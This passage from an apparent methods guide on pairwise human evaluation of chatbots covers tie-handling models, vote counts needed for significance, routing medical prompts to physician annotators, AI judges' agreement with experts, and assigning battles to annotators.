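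One tie parameter may still be too few. Ameli and colleagues fitted both versions to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, 20.4% of them ties, and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Letting the tendency to tie differ from pair to pair cut these errors about a hundredfold. But their largest model had 3,225 parameters, compared with 130 for the basic Rao–Kupper version, and predicted individual votes only slightly better, lowering the average loss (a measure of error) from 1.0095 to 1.0044. The order of the top-ranked chatbots changed little between methods, while lower ranks moved more. Half-votes are probably good enough for a team that only wants to find the best model.

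The choice has small effects in training too. Guo and colleagues built their TODO method on Rao and Kupper's formula, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tries both versions. Liu and colleagues, who proved that forced guesses make preferences look weaker, also give a formula for how much. With the hypothetical study's θ of 1.67, random guesses would shrink the strength ratio from 1.21 to 1.20. Even for very unequal responses, the ratio would shrink by at most 12%. The shrinkage grows with θ, so it would be larger on tasks where ties are more common.

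### Counting "both bad" separately

All of these methods treat "both good" and "both bad" alike. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, separate them by adding an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1 to Rao and Kupper's formulas. The chance of a "both bad" vote is then:

1 / (1 + a + b)

If A and B both have a strength of 1, a third of their battles should end in "both bad", compared with only a ninth if both have a strength of 4. These two cases are identical in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but here a higher strength also means that people reject the model's answers less often. Frick and colleagues also let the strengths and the tie parameter depend on the prompt, since some questions produce more ties than others.

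But people's standards rise over time, as the first section described, so a strength based partly on "both bad" votes would fall even if the model stayed the same. Chen and colleagues removed most of the rise in these votes by using votes on other unchanged models from the same month as a reference, which cut the average monthly rise for each model from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points. A team with two models and 500 votes doesn't need any of this and can just report the number of "both bad" votes.

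### How many votes a comparison needs

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee gives a simple rule for planning a study. It uses the preference margin, which is a model's share of decisive votes minus one half:

decisive votes needed ≈ 2.63 / margin²

The 2.63 depends on how much risk the team accepts. Lee allows a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal models and asks for 90% power, which is the chance of finding a real difference. These percentages correspond to the values 1.960 and 1.282 in a normal distribution, and (1.960 + 1.282)² / 4 is about 2.63.

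A's margin is 0.56 − 0.50, or 0.06. The rule gives 2.63 / 0.06², or about 731 decisive votes. Only three-quarters of the team's battles produced one, so it would need about 974 battles, almost twice as many as it has. The requirement rises quickly as the margin shrinks:

| Better model's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed | Battles needed with 25% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 263 | 351 |
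| 56% | 731 | 974 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 1,403 |
| 53% | 2,922 | 3,896 |
| 52% | 6,575 | 8,767 |

The figures in the last column depend on the tie rate. Using Lee's median tie rate on Chatbot Arena, 11.4%, would reduce the 974 battles to about 825. For a team comparing similar models, the rate for closely matched pairs, 21.1%, is a better guide, and it would reduce the 974 to about 926.

Many comparisons are easier than this one. Among 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each, Lee found a median margin of 0.32, for which 26 votes would be enough. But six of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the team would need about 500 votes for a margin of 0.07, the median of those six. Close contests were more common in BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them, and 27 of 66 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less.

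Lee also examined two ways to reduce the number of votes needed. One is to test each type of prompt briefly and then concentrate on the types that best separate the models. Lee proves that when the difference between the models is spread evenly over many types, no such scheme does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is. In a replay of Arena votes, the scheme did not improve results on average. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%.

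The other way is to use a curated set of prompts such as MT-Bench. Lee reports that preferences vary about a third less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Arena, which should make differences easier to detect, but only for the kind of prompt in the set. Lee also says MT-Bench produces larger margins, but the reported figures don't clearly support this. The median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena, and the 10th percentile was also lower on MT-Bench, at 0.047 compared with 0.082.

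To find the margin, Lee suggests a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive votes, which is too few for a close comparison. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 70%, so the pilot can't show which model is ahead. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision. If the hypothetical team would switch models for a 55% share but not for less, it should plan for 1,403 battles, whatever the pilot shows.

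### Why a significant result may not repeat

The team has about half the battles that the rule requires, yet its result is statistically significant. The usual test divides the difference between wins and losses by the square root of their sum:

z = (210 − 165) / √(210 + 165) ≈ 2.3

If the models were equally good, z would be beyond 1.96 in either direction in only 5% of studies, and beyond 2.3 in about 2%. So the team has reasonable evidence that A is better.

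Lee's rule instead accounts for how likely a new study is to reach significance. Suppose A's true share is exactly 56% and the team repeats the study with 375 decisive votes. The new z will vary around 2.3 with a standard deviation of about one, so it will exceed 1.96 only about 64% of the time. More than a third of identical studies would miss a real difference. To raise the chance of significance to 90%, the average z has to be 1.96 + 1.28, or 3.24, which takes the 731 votes.

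The true share may also be lower than 56%, since the 95% interval for the team's result runs from 51% to 61%. With 375 decisive votes, a lead is significant only if the winner gets at least 55% of them. If A's true share is near the lower end of the interval, a repeat of the study would probably not find a significant lead. At a true share of 53%, for example, the study would find A significantly ahead only about one time in five, and each of those results would exaggerate A's lead.

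The result is still useful. If A and B cost the same, the team can choose A, since A is probably better and a mistake would do little harm. If switching is expensive, the team should fix the final number of battles before collecting more. Testing once at 500 battles and again at 974, with 1.96 as the threshold both times, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%. The extra battles also need new prompts, because more votes on the same 500 prompts add less information, as a later section explains.

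### Whether ties make a difference harder to detect

Lee drops ties and describes this as the best case, arguing that including them can only reduce the information in each vote. Lee also recalculated the margins of the Arena pairs with ties included. One pair in ten had a margin below 0.133 without ties, 0.105 when ties counted as half-votes, and 0.093 when they counted against one model. According to Lee, these margins require 186, 300 and 385 votes respectively. Those numbers are about a quarter higher than 2.63 / margin² gives, but the comparison has a more serious problem.

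The rule assumes that each vote counts as either 0 or 1. A half-vote lies between them, so a set of votes with many ties varies less, and the team can measure a smaller margin just as reliably. In the general battles, half-votes reduce A's margin from 0.06 to 0.045 and the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, from 0.0258 to 0.0194. Both shrink to three-quarters of their size, so z, the margin divided by the standard error, stays at 2.3. The match is exact when the standard error is calculated as if the models were equal, because the number of ties then cancels out. Davidson's version also gives 2.3.

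If the team put the half-vote margin into Lee's rule, it would get 2.63 / 0.045², or about 1,299 battles instead of 974. That would be the right number if annotators had to settle each tie by tossing a coin, because this would shrink the margin to 0.045 without reducing the variation. Edwards similarly points out that chess results carry finer information when draws are possible. If ν is 2, the variance of the estimated strengths is half what it would be without draws.

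Lee is right that ties don't help show which model is better, but dropping them doesn't help either. Researchers who find no difference when counting ties as half-votes won't find one by leaving them out. Ties are expensive because the team pays for 500 judgments and gets only 375 that favor a model.

Counting ties against one model changes the test. A's 42% is significantly below 50% (z = −3.6), even though A won more battles than B. This only shows that A wins fewer than half of all battles. Lee's third figure, the 385 votes, therefore has little to do with detecting which model is better.

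### What ties reveal about models and prompts

Under both tie models, ties are most common between chatbots of similar strength, but this need not be true in practice. Guo and colleagues mention cricket, where draws depend little on how strong the teams are. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ties between chatbots depend mainly on the prompt.

In a rating system that updates after each vote, a tie moves the two ratings closer together. If A leads B by 100 Elo points, its expected score is 0.64. A tie counts as only 0.5, so A loses points and B gains them. This adjustment is a mistake if the tie comes from the prompt rather than from the models.

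The researchers tested this on three sets of Arena battles: 106,000 between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that interpret images. Ties made up 30% to 40% of each set. A rating system went through the battles in chronological order, predicting a win, a loss or a tie from the current ratings and then updating them. The researchers compared this usual procedure with one that skipped the updates after ties.

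Skipping the updates improved the predictions by 3.0% with Elo, 1.1% with Bradley–Terry, 0.7% with Glicko-2 and 0.5% with TrueSkill. These are relative gains. On the search battles, for instance, Bradley–Terry went from 46.3% correct to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random didn't improve the predictions, so the gain didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

The gains are small but appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. They are good evidence about systems that update ratings after each vote, where every update adds some noise. They matter less for a team that analyzes all its votes at once, because counting ties as half-votes and dropping them then give the same z when comparing two models.

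To see which prompts lead to ties, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Most other ratings made no clear difference, though the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties. This makes sense because two models can name the capital of France equally well even if one is much better at writing code.

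Tang and colleagues found that the gap between two models' ratings made little difference to how often they tied. Across all 106,000 text battles, ties were about equally common at every gap size except the widest tenth, where they were 4% to 11% less likely. Lee found a much stronger link across pairs of Arena models, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and margin. Closely matched pairs had nearly twice the median tie rate.

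Lee compares averages for whole pairs of models, while Tang and colleagues look at single battles. This difference can explain at most part of the disagreement between their results. Averaging removes much of the variation between prompts, so a correlation between averages can be strong even when closeness explains little about any one vote. But each tenth of the text battles contains more than 10,000 votes, enough to average out the prompts there too. If ties were twice as common between close models, the tenth with the smallest gaps should have shown it.

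A more likely reason is that the two studies cover different ranges of models. The higher-rated model won only about 61% of the decisive votes on text models, which suggests that most of those battles were fairly even. In Lee's median pair, the better model won 82% of decisive votes. Davidson's formula predicts that the tie rate changes very little over the narrower range. If equal models tie in 36% of battles, the formula gives 35% ties when the better model wins 61% of decisive votes, and 33% when it wins 75%. The 33% rate is about 9% below the rate for equal models, close to what Tang and colleagues found for the widest gaps. Their results are therefore compatible with the tie models they question.

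The range doesn't fully explain Lee's result, however. Given a 21.1% tie rate in close pairs, Davidson's formula predicts about 17% ties at Lee's median margin, and Rao and Kupper's predicts about 15%, but Lee's median tie rate was 11.4%. Chance may account for some of the difference. If Lee calculated tie rates for the same 34 pairs as in the main analysis, the 21.1% is the median of only six pairs.

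The studies may also have counted different votes as ties. In Chen and colleagues' data, 18.7% of votes were ordinary ties and 17.0% were "both bad", for a total of 35.7%. That total is near the middle of the 30% to 40% range that Tang and colleagues report, so Tang and colleagues probably combined the two. Lee's tie rates probably leave out "both bad" votes, as discussed in the previous section.

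Combining ordinary ties with "both bad" votes could hide a link between ties and how close two models are in quality, because the two kinds of vote don't always rise and fall together. Chen and colleagues found that when "both bad" votes on unchanged models became more common, decisive votes fell and ordinary ties stayed the same. Two weak models can both fail a hard prompt even if one is clearly better on most prompts. The public Arena data record the two answers separately, so researchers could find out whether either is linked to closeness by calculating both rates at each level of closeness.

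The hypothetical team can't conclude from its 125 ties that A and B are about equally good. With the tie parameter it estimated, Davidson's formula predicts 25% ties whether the models are equal or A wins 56% of decisive votes. The team will learn more by reading the tied prompts. If most are easy questions that both models answered well, harder prompts would separate the models better, though the result would apply to harder questions than the team's users usually ask.

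## Cases that need specialist knowledge, with medicine as the main example

The hypothetical team still has 100 medical battles to judge. Suppose one prompt asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood pressure tablet. Model A gives a clear, friendly answer that leaves out the risk to the kidneys, and model B gives a drier answer that includes it. A general annotator who doesn't know about the risk has good reason to vote for A. The instructions allow that annotator to skip the battle, but people seldom notice a missing fact they never knew.

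### Where lay and expert judgments differ

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written the way patients write them. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three chatbots, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favorably, with little difference between them. It is fair to ask patients about the qualities they rated, such as trust and ease of understanding, but these ratings were an unreliable guide to accuracy. Among Gemini's answers, laypeople put more trust in those the physicians rated more accurate, but among ChatGPT's, they found the more accurate and complete answers harder to understand.

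In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in emotional support. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied once without special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The "friend" was more likely to endorse the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame, and the "therapist" was more likely to suggest another way of seeing it. Two raters with clinical training and 94 lay adults then judged a sample of the replies.

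Both trained raters marked the same 30 instances of endorsement, and the majority vote of the lay raters picked up 18 of them, or 60%. With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. It may be lower for subtle cases, because these 30 were clear enough for both trained raters to notice. The lay raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since some users are right about who wronged them, but a vote on helpfulness doesn't measure how often it happens.

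Lay and expert judges can also agree. In Google's 2023 study of Med-PaLM, an early medical language model, clinicians found that 92.6% of its answers matched the scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% for a more general model and 92.9% for answers by other clinicians. Lay raters called 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 60.6% for the general model and 91.1% for the clinicians. Both groups rated the general model far below the other two, but the clinicians saw almost no gap between Med-PaLM and other clinicians, while the lay raters saw one of about 11 percentage points.

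Laypeople can therefore recognize a much weaker model, and they are the right people to ask whether an answer is clear. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) divides the criteria between patients, who rated how understandable, trustworthy and reassuring each answer was, and medical professionals, who rated its clinical accuracy, style and precision of language. The trust ratings need careful interpretation, because a patient may trust a wrong answer that sounds confident.

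### Deciding who is qualified

Even among physicians, the result can depend on seniority. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared answers from AMIE, Google's medical AI system, with answers from the people who wrote the eye cases. The raters didn't know who had written which. Residents, who are still training as specialists, preferred AMIE in 67% of comparisons and fellows in 55%, but consultants, the most senior group, favored the human answers and preferred AMIE in only 36%.

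The study doesn't show which group was right. The consultants may have seen errors that the residents missed, or they may have preferred answers written in their own profession's style. The raters as a whole scored AMIE higher on all five detailed criteria, but preferred it in only 52.7% of comparisons. An organizer should decide what level of experience counts as expert before seeing any votes, and report it with the results.

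The physicians' specialty matters too. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 physicians in the United States compared answers to 620 questions from 30 specialties, each working in their own field. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) had three doctors, specialists in radiology and pathology, compare answers to questions that members of the public had typed into a medical chatbot. The doctors agreed on correctness in fewer than half of the comparisons. The mismatch between their specialties and the questions may explain part of the difference in agreement, but the two studies also used different models, questions and answer scales.

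Organizers also have to check that annotators have the qualifications they claim. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (*CQA-EVAL*, 2025) hired six physicians through the freelance platform Upwork. They checked credentials as well as they could, but acknowledge that some might have been out of date or false. As a second check, they ran two pilot rounds in which candidates had to explain any large disagreement with the others. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (*Med-RewardBench*, 2025) chose three registered general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience and trained them on a written guideline.

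Public arenas for experts have less control. On *MedArena* (2026), clinicians ask their own question, compare answers from two unnamed models, and choose one answer, "Tie" or "Neither". Slides from Stanford University, where researchers built the site, list 290 clinicians. About a third signed up through Doximity, a network for medical professionals, and the rest used Google accounts. More than 80% of the Doximity group were physicians. The site asks for credentials but makes specialty and years of experience optional, so researchers can't always compare junior clinicians with senior ones. SciArena, which the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2025, is a similar arena for questions about scientific literature. It collected its first 13,000 votes from 102 researchers whom the organizers had selected.

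The hypothetical team's medical prompts are everyday questions, so physicians with several years in general practice suit the task better than narrow specialists. The team asks its three physicians for proof of their license and records each one's specialty and years of practice.

### Flagging and routing the prompts

The team has to find the medical prompts before it assigns any battles. Otherwise, general annotators will vote on some of them. It follows this procedure:

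1. Flag every prompt whose answers an annotator couldn't judge without medical knowledge.
2. Have a person check the flagged prompts and return the rest to the general pool.
3. Send each remaining battle to a physician whose specialty and experience fit the question.
4. Give the physician current treatment guidelines and a drug reference, and allow searches.
5. Offer a skip with two possible reasons. "Outside my knowledge" sends the battle to another physician, and "faulty prompt or response" sends it back to the team.
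6. If two physicians vote for opposite responses, ask a senior physician to read their reasons and decide.

The flag should depend on the knowledge needed to judge the responses, not on the topic. A request for a get-well card mentions illness, but anyone can judge the card. A question about marathon training may need a physician if the user mentions chest pain.

An AI model can make the first selection of specialist questions. Hosseini and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out the medical questions among 2,698 queries. Two people agreed on 94% of a sample of 337 queries, and GPT-4 matched them on 91% of those. After GPT-4's selection and a check of its spelling corrections, 1,446 questions remained. A person then removed 148 that were not clear medical questions.

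The human check matters more when medical prompts are rare. About half of the queries in that study were medical, because they came from a medical chatbot. Suppose that only 200 of 10,000 everyday prompts are medical and that the model sorts 91% of each kind correctly. It will flag 182 medical prompts and 882 others, so about five out of six flagged prompts won't need a physician. It will also miss 18 medical prompts. General annotators can skip some of these when they lack the knowledge to judge them, and the team can then pass those prompts to a physician.

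Reference material should help physicians check facts without steering their votes. In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave three biomedical experts 1,000 pairs of answers and let them use academic search engines. But the screen also showed GPT-4's score and comments for each answer. The experts overruled GPT-4 on 163 of the 777 pairs that remained in the final set, and they might have overruled it on more if they hadn't seen its opinion.

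The same study had a single skip button for both lack of knowledge and faulty questions or answers, with a comment box for the reason. Separate options work better, because faulty comparisons should be removed from the study, while difficult ones should go to someone else. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect and could abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge. The median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. If a study drops the questions that raters skip for this reason, the remaining questions will be easier than the ones users ask.

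Physicians also differ in how readily they skip. On the hardest questions in that study, the middle half of the skip rates ran from 7% to 41%. A physician who never skips may be well informed or overconfident, so the team should look at each physician's skips as well as the total.

Philipp and colleagues had two physicians judge most of the questions and brought in a tenth physician where the first two reached no majority. The extra vote resolved 2,537 of 2,770 disputed answers, or 92%. A third vote on a question with two possible answers nearly always produces a majority, so the high rate is weak evidence that the decisions were right. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, had their senior physician examine why people and an AI judge had disagreed. The physician reviewed 74 disputed cases and identified six recurring causes,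 including invented medical terms and errors in material that the question hadn't asked for. A team can use such a list to improve its instructions.

When physicians disagree, the senior physician should decide the result of the comparison, but the team should keep the original votes. If the team calculates agreement after these disputes are resolved, it will overstate how often its physicians agreed.

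### How far experts agree, and on what

Physicians sometimes agree little more often than chance would predict. Hosseini and colleagues had two doctors compare each of 400 pairs of answers on six criteria, choosing response A, response B, "Tie (equally good)" or "Neither (equally bad)" for each. On correctness, the doctors made the same choice for 36% to 49% of questions, depending on which models they were comparing, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.07 to 0.27. On bias, they agreed at least 92% of the time, but they chose one option so often that chance alone would have produced nearly the same figure.

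Most of the doctors' disagreements were about whether either response was better. Across 2,400 judgments, they disagreed 1,239 times but voted for opposite responses in only 138 cases. In another 991, one doctor preferred a response and the other called a tie of either kind. The hypothetical team therefore asks a senior physician to settle only opposite votes. If the same pattern held, the physician would review about 6% of judgments instead of 52%.

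The option labels may have added to the confusion. One question was "Which answer poses a higher risk of causing harm?" For two harmless answers, a doctor could reasonably choose "equally good", or could read "Neither" as meaning that neither answer was harmful. The options should fit each question. Here they could be "A", "B", "both equally risky" and "neither is risky".

Agreement also varies with the criterion. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.94 for five experts who rated treatment recommendations. These high values describe the average of all five ratings, which is steadier than any one of them. If R is the reliability of the average, the reliability of a single expert is

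R / (5 − 4R)

This gives 0.37 to 0.76, a better guide to what to expect when one physician judges each battle. The table below compares the criteria on which experts agreed most and least in three studies. Each study used a different measure, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Measure | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Weighted kappa, two trained raters | Soothing the user, 0.80 | Endorsing the user's view, 0.40 |
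| Bologna and colleagues | Randolph's kappa, three physicians per answer | Correctness, 0.74 | Warning of risks, 0.24 |
| *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* | Reliability of a single expert | Western diagnosis, 0.76 | How to take the medicine, 0.37 |

Experts seem to agree most when they can check a statement in the answer against established knowledge, and less when they have to notice what an answer leaves out or interpret what it implies. The evidence for this pattern is modest. Chi and colleagues' figures come from 60 responses, and the 95% interval for endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one in three on a three-point scale, regardless of how often raters choose each answer. Because the physicians rated most answers correct, the usual correction for chance agreement would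 probably give a lower figure for correctness.

Some reports of agreement are less impressive than they sound. When Ding and colleagues rechecked 84 uncertain cases, at least two of their three practitioners agreed on every one. If the practitioners had to choose one of two responses, this was guaranteed, because at least two of three people must then make the same choice.

### Whole answers or single sentences

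Bologna and colleagues also tested whether physicians agree more when they judge an answer one sentence at a time. They used 100 questions from real patients, each with three answers, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each of the 300 answers, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by judging up to six of its sentences.

Kappa for correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences. Kappa for relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, presumably because a sentence that seems irrelevant alone may make sense as part of the answer. No format made the physicians consistent at noticing missing warnings about risks, where kappa was 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

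The format also changed which answers did best. Physicians' answers were the shortest. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians scored 0.78 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When raters judged each sentence separately, the physicians scored 0.99, GPT-4 0.98 and Llama 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for quality. That is plausible, but rating by sentence doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with two correct sentences gets full marks for correctness even if it lacks a needed warning.

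Judging up to six sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the whole answer. Judging three sentences took about as long as judging the whole answer, and the results still correlated strongly with those from six. For a pairwise study, a simple compromise is to have physicians mark any false or dangerous sentence in each response before they vote on the pair. This requires them to look for errors while still considering each answer as a whole when they vote.

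OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) handles omissions differently. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote lists of what a good response should include or avoid, and an AI model checks responses against the lists. A grader no longer has to think of a missing warning because it is already on the list. Physicians may still disagree about what belongs on the lists.

### Leaving the prompts out or letting annotators look things up

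The easiest way to handle specialist prompts is to leave them out. The hypothetical team would then choose model A because it scored 54.5% on general questions, even though the assistant would still receive medical ones. A study that excludes specialist prompts should say so next to its result, because readers will otherwise assume the ranking covers everything users ask.

The saving may also be small. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study needed about four minutes per answer, which suggests eight minutes for a pair and 13 hours for 100 battles. One vote on every medical battle would cost about $330 at the $25 an hour they earned, or $2,000 at $150 an hour.

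Letting general annotators search the web takes more of their time and helps with only some questions. They can look up whether an answer states the correct maximum dose of a common painkiller. But an annotator who doesn't suspect that two drugs interact has no reason to search for the interaction, and searching a vague description of symptoms may turn up ten plausible web pages. A team can test this approach by having general annotators use web search to judge 30 battles that physicians have already judged. If the annotators often vote for the response the physicians voted against, searching isn't enough.

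### Using an AI model as the judge

An AI judge is fast and cheap, and many studies report that it agrees well with physicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83, across the 13 studies compared on that measure. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78, across the ten studies compared on kappa.

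These figures depend on what counts as the experts' answer. In one study from the review, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. The first figure is always higher. Suppose, for example, an AI judge and three physicians are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. The AI judge will agree with any one physician 82% of the time, with the majority 88%, and with at least one 93%. The gap in the study is much larger than the five-point gap in this example, which suggests that the experts often disagreed with one another.

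Philipp and colleagues' results show how the choice of comparison can make an AI judge look better or worse than a physician:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One physician with another | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the consensus of ten physicians | 0.694 |
| One physician with the consensus of the other nine | 0.709 |

The fair comparison for Google's Gemini 3 Flash is with the last row, where the model falls just short. Comparing it with the first row makes it seem more reliable than a physician, but a consensus is easier to agree with than an individual because it averages out personal errors. The same effect appears in Chi and colleagues' study, where the two trained raters agreed with each other on endorsement at 0.40, while two AI judges agreed with the raters' average at 0.63 and 0.65.

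In Lasik and colleagues' study, the experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.92, while the AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with them at only 0.65. The 0.92 probably overstates how well physicians agree in general, because it comes from a small set of control questions and leaves out one expert whose answers differed from the rest. The AI judge was also more lenient than the experts, which is more informative than the gap in kappa. It accepted 270 of 743 answers as correct, and the experts accepted 220. The AI judge relied more on overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the response.

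AI judges also seldom abstain when they can't judge. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained in Philipp and colleagues' study, even on the hardest questions. Four of the five models that judged their own answers also rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favorably than models from other families did. A bias that large would easily decide a close contest such as the one between A and B. The judges in that study were mostly small models on low reasoning settings, and a stronger model may do better.

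Most of these results concern whether a single answer is correct, often judged against an official answer. Choosing the better of two plausible answers is a different task. When Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same pairs in reverse order, the two models' verdicts changed in about 17% of cases.

An AI judge is most useful for deciding where physicians should spend their time. The hypothetical team could have a model from a different company than A or B judge every medical battle with the answers shown in both orders, then ask a second physician wherever the model disagrees with the first. The physicians should vote before they see the model's verdict, and the team should count only the physicians' votes. A disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and sometimes it will be the physician.

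### Combining medical and general results

The physicians prefer model A in 30 of the 100 medical battles, prefer model B in 50, and call 20 ties. When a physician skips a battle, a colleague judges it, so all 100 have a result. A's half-vote score is (30 + 10) / 100, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 49%. B is probably the better model for medical questions, although A is ahead on general ones.

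The team can combine the two results in several ways:

| Result | Calculation | A's half-vote score |
|---|---|---|
| General battles | 272.5 / 500 | 54.5% |
| Medical battles | 40 / 100 | 40.0% |
| All battles pooled | 312.5 / 600 | 52.1% |
| Weighted for 2% medical use | 0.98 × 54.5% + 0.02 × 40% | 54.2% |

The pooled score is misleading. A wins 240 of the 600 battles and loses 215, which gives a z of only 1.2, so the models appear to be about equal. But A does significantly better on general questions (z = 2.3), and B does significantly better on medical ones (z = 2.2).

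If the pooled score is used to predict what users will prefer, it also gives medical questions far too much weight. They make up 17% of the study, but the team expects them to be only 2% of what users ask. Including so many was reasonable, because at 2% a 600-battle study would have only 12 medical prompts, too few to learn anything about them.

Weighting each group by its share of use corrects this and gives 54.2%, the best single estimate of how A would do across all users' questions. But the medical result barely affects this score, which would still be 53.4% if A had lost every medical battle.

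The weighted score also counts a worse medical answer as no more serious than a worse recipe. The two models would tie only if medical questions had 31% of the total weight. Medical questions make up 2% of use, so each would have to count about 22 times as much as a general question. Some teams would consider that excessive, and others would say that a missed drug interaction matters far more than 22 worse recipes. Readers can choose their own weights only if the team reports the two scores separately, with the number of battles and the kind of annotator for each.

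Different people judged the medical and general battles, so the gap of 14.5 percentage points may come partly from the annotators. Physicians might prefer B's style on any subject. The team can check this by having the physicians judge 50 of the general battles as well. If they lean toward B there too, the medical result is weaker evidence of B's medical knowledge than it seems.

If the gap holds up, the assistant could send medical questions to B and the rest to A, instead of using one model for everything. With the 91% accurate flag from the earlier example, B would receive 182 of every 200 medical questions. It would also receive 882 general ones, but A's lead on those is small, so users would lose little.

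## Dividing the battles among annotators

The hypothetical team must divide 500 general battles among ten annotators and 100 medical battles among three physicians. The simplest method is a shared queue, in which everyone takes the next battle until none are left, but it gives the fastest annotators the most influence and doesn't let the team measure how often annotators agree. The team can avoid both problems by deciding who judges which battles before voting starts.

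### How to test an assignment

The most detailed evidence comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators. The ratings covered 181 English documents, with 15 German and 13 Chinese translations of each. Raters marked the errors in one translation at a time, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Each translation had three raters, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese.

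Because every translation had three ratings, the researchers could simulate studies that had collected only one or two. They set a rule for assigning translations to raters, simulated many studies that followed it (usually 250), and checked how often those studies ranked the translation systems the same way.

Their measure, the stable ranking probability, compares two simulated studies at a time. Suppose the first study finds system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. The comparison passes only if the second study ranks both pairs the same way, whether or not the differences are significant again. The stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons that pass. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict test because many of the systems differed so much that almost any study would rank them correctly, and less strict measures hardly varied from one rule to another.

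A stable ranking can still be wrong. If one biased person rated everything, every repeat with that person would give much the same ranking.

### Which battles go to the same person

When raters judge one translation at a time, a system can gain an advantage if a lenient rater happens to get most of its translations. Riley and colleagues found that, compared with no grouping, giving all the translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for German and raised it substantially for Chinese. Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system, but of different documents, also helped, though generally less.

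The same annotator judges both responses in a battle, so a harsh annotator is harsh on both. A study of two models therefore needs no further grouping, but a study of three or more needs one person to judge every battle on a given prompt. Otherwise, if an annotator who likes short answers compares models A and B, and one who likes thorough answers compares B and C, the ranking depends partly on who received which battle. Grouping the battles by prompt also saves reading time.

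In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) grouped their battles by case. They compared questions that a Supreme Court justice might ask a lawyer, eight written by AI systems and one from the real transcript. These nine questions make 36 pairs, and an annotator who had read the case judged all 36 before moving on. But those votes all depend on one person's reading of one case, so they contain less information than 36 votes on different cases.

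Song and colleagues also adopted the grouping for their direct comparisons of translations. The same three annotators judged every translation of a document, and eight people divided the Chinese-to-English work about evenly. One of the eight marked far more errors than the others. Excluding everything that person had judged cut the data from 38 documents to 16, and from 377 passages to 220. A loss of about this size is expected, because when three of eight people judge each passage, any one person judges about three-eighths of the passages. In a study where most battles get one vote and ten people share the work, removing one person would discard about a tenth of the results.

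### How evenly to spread the work

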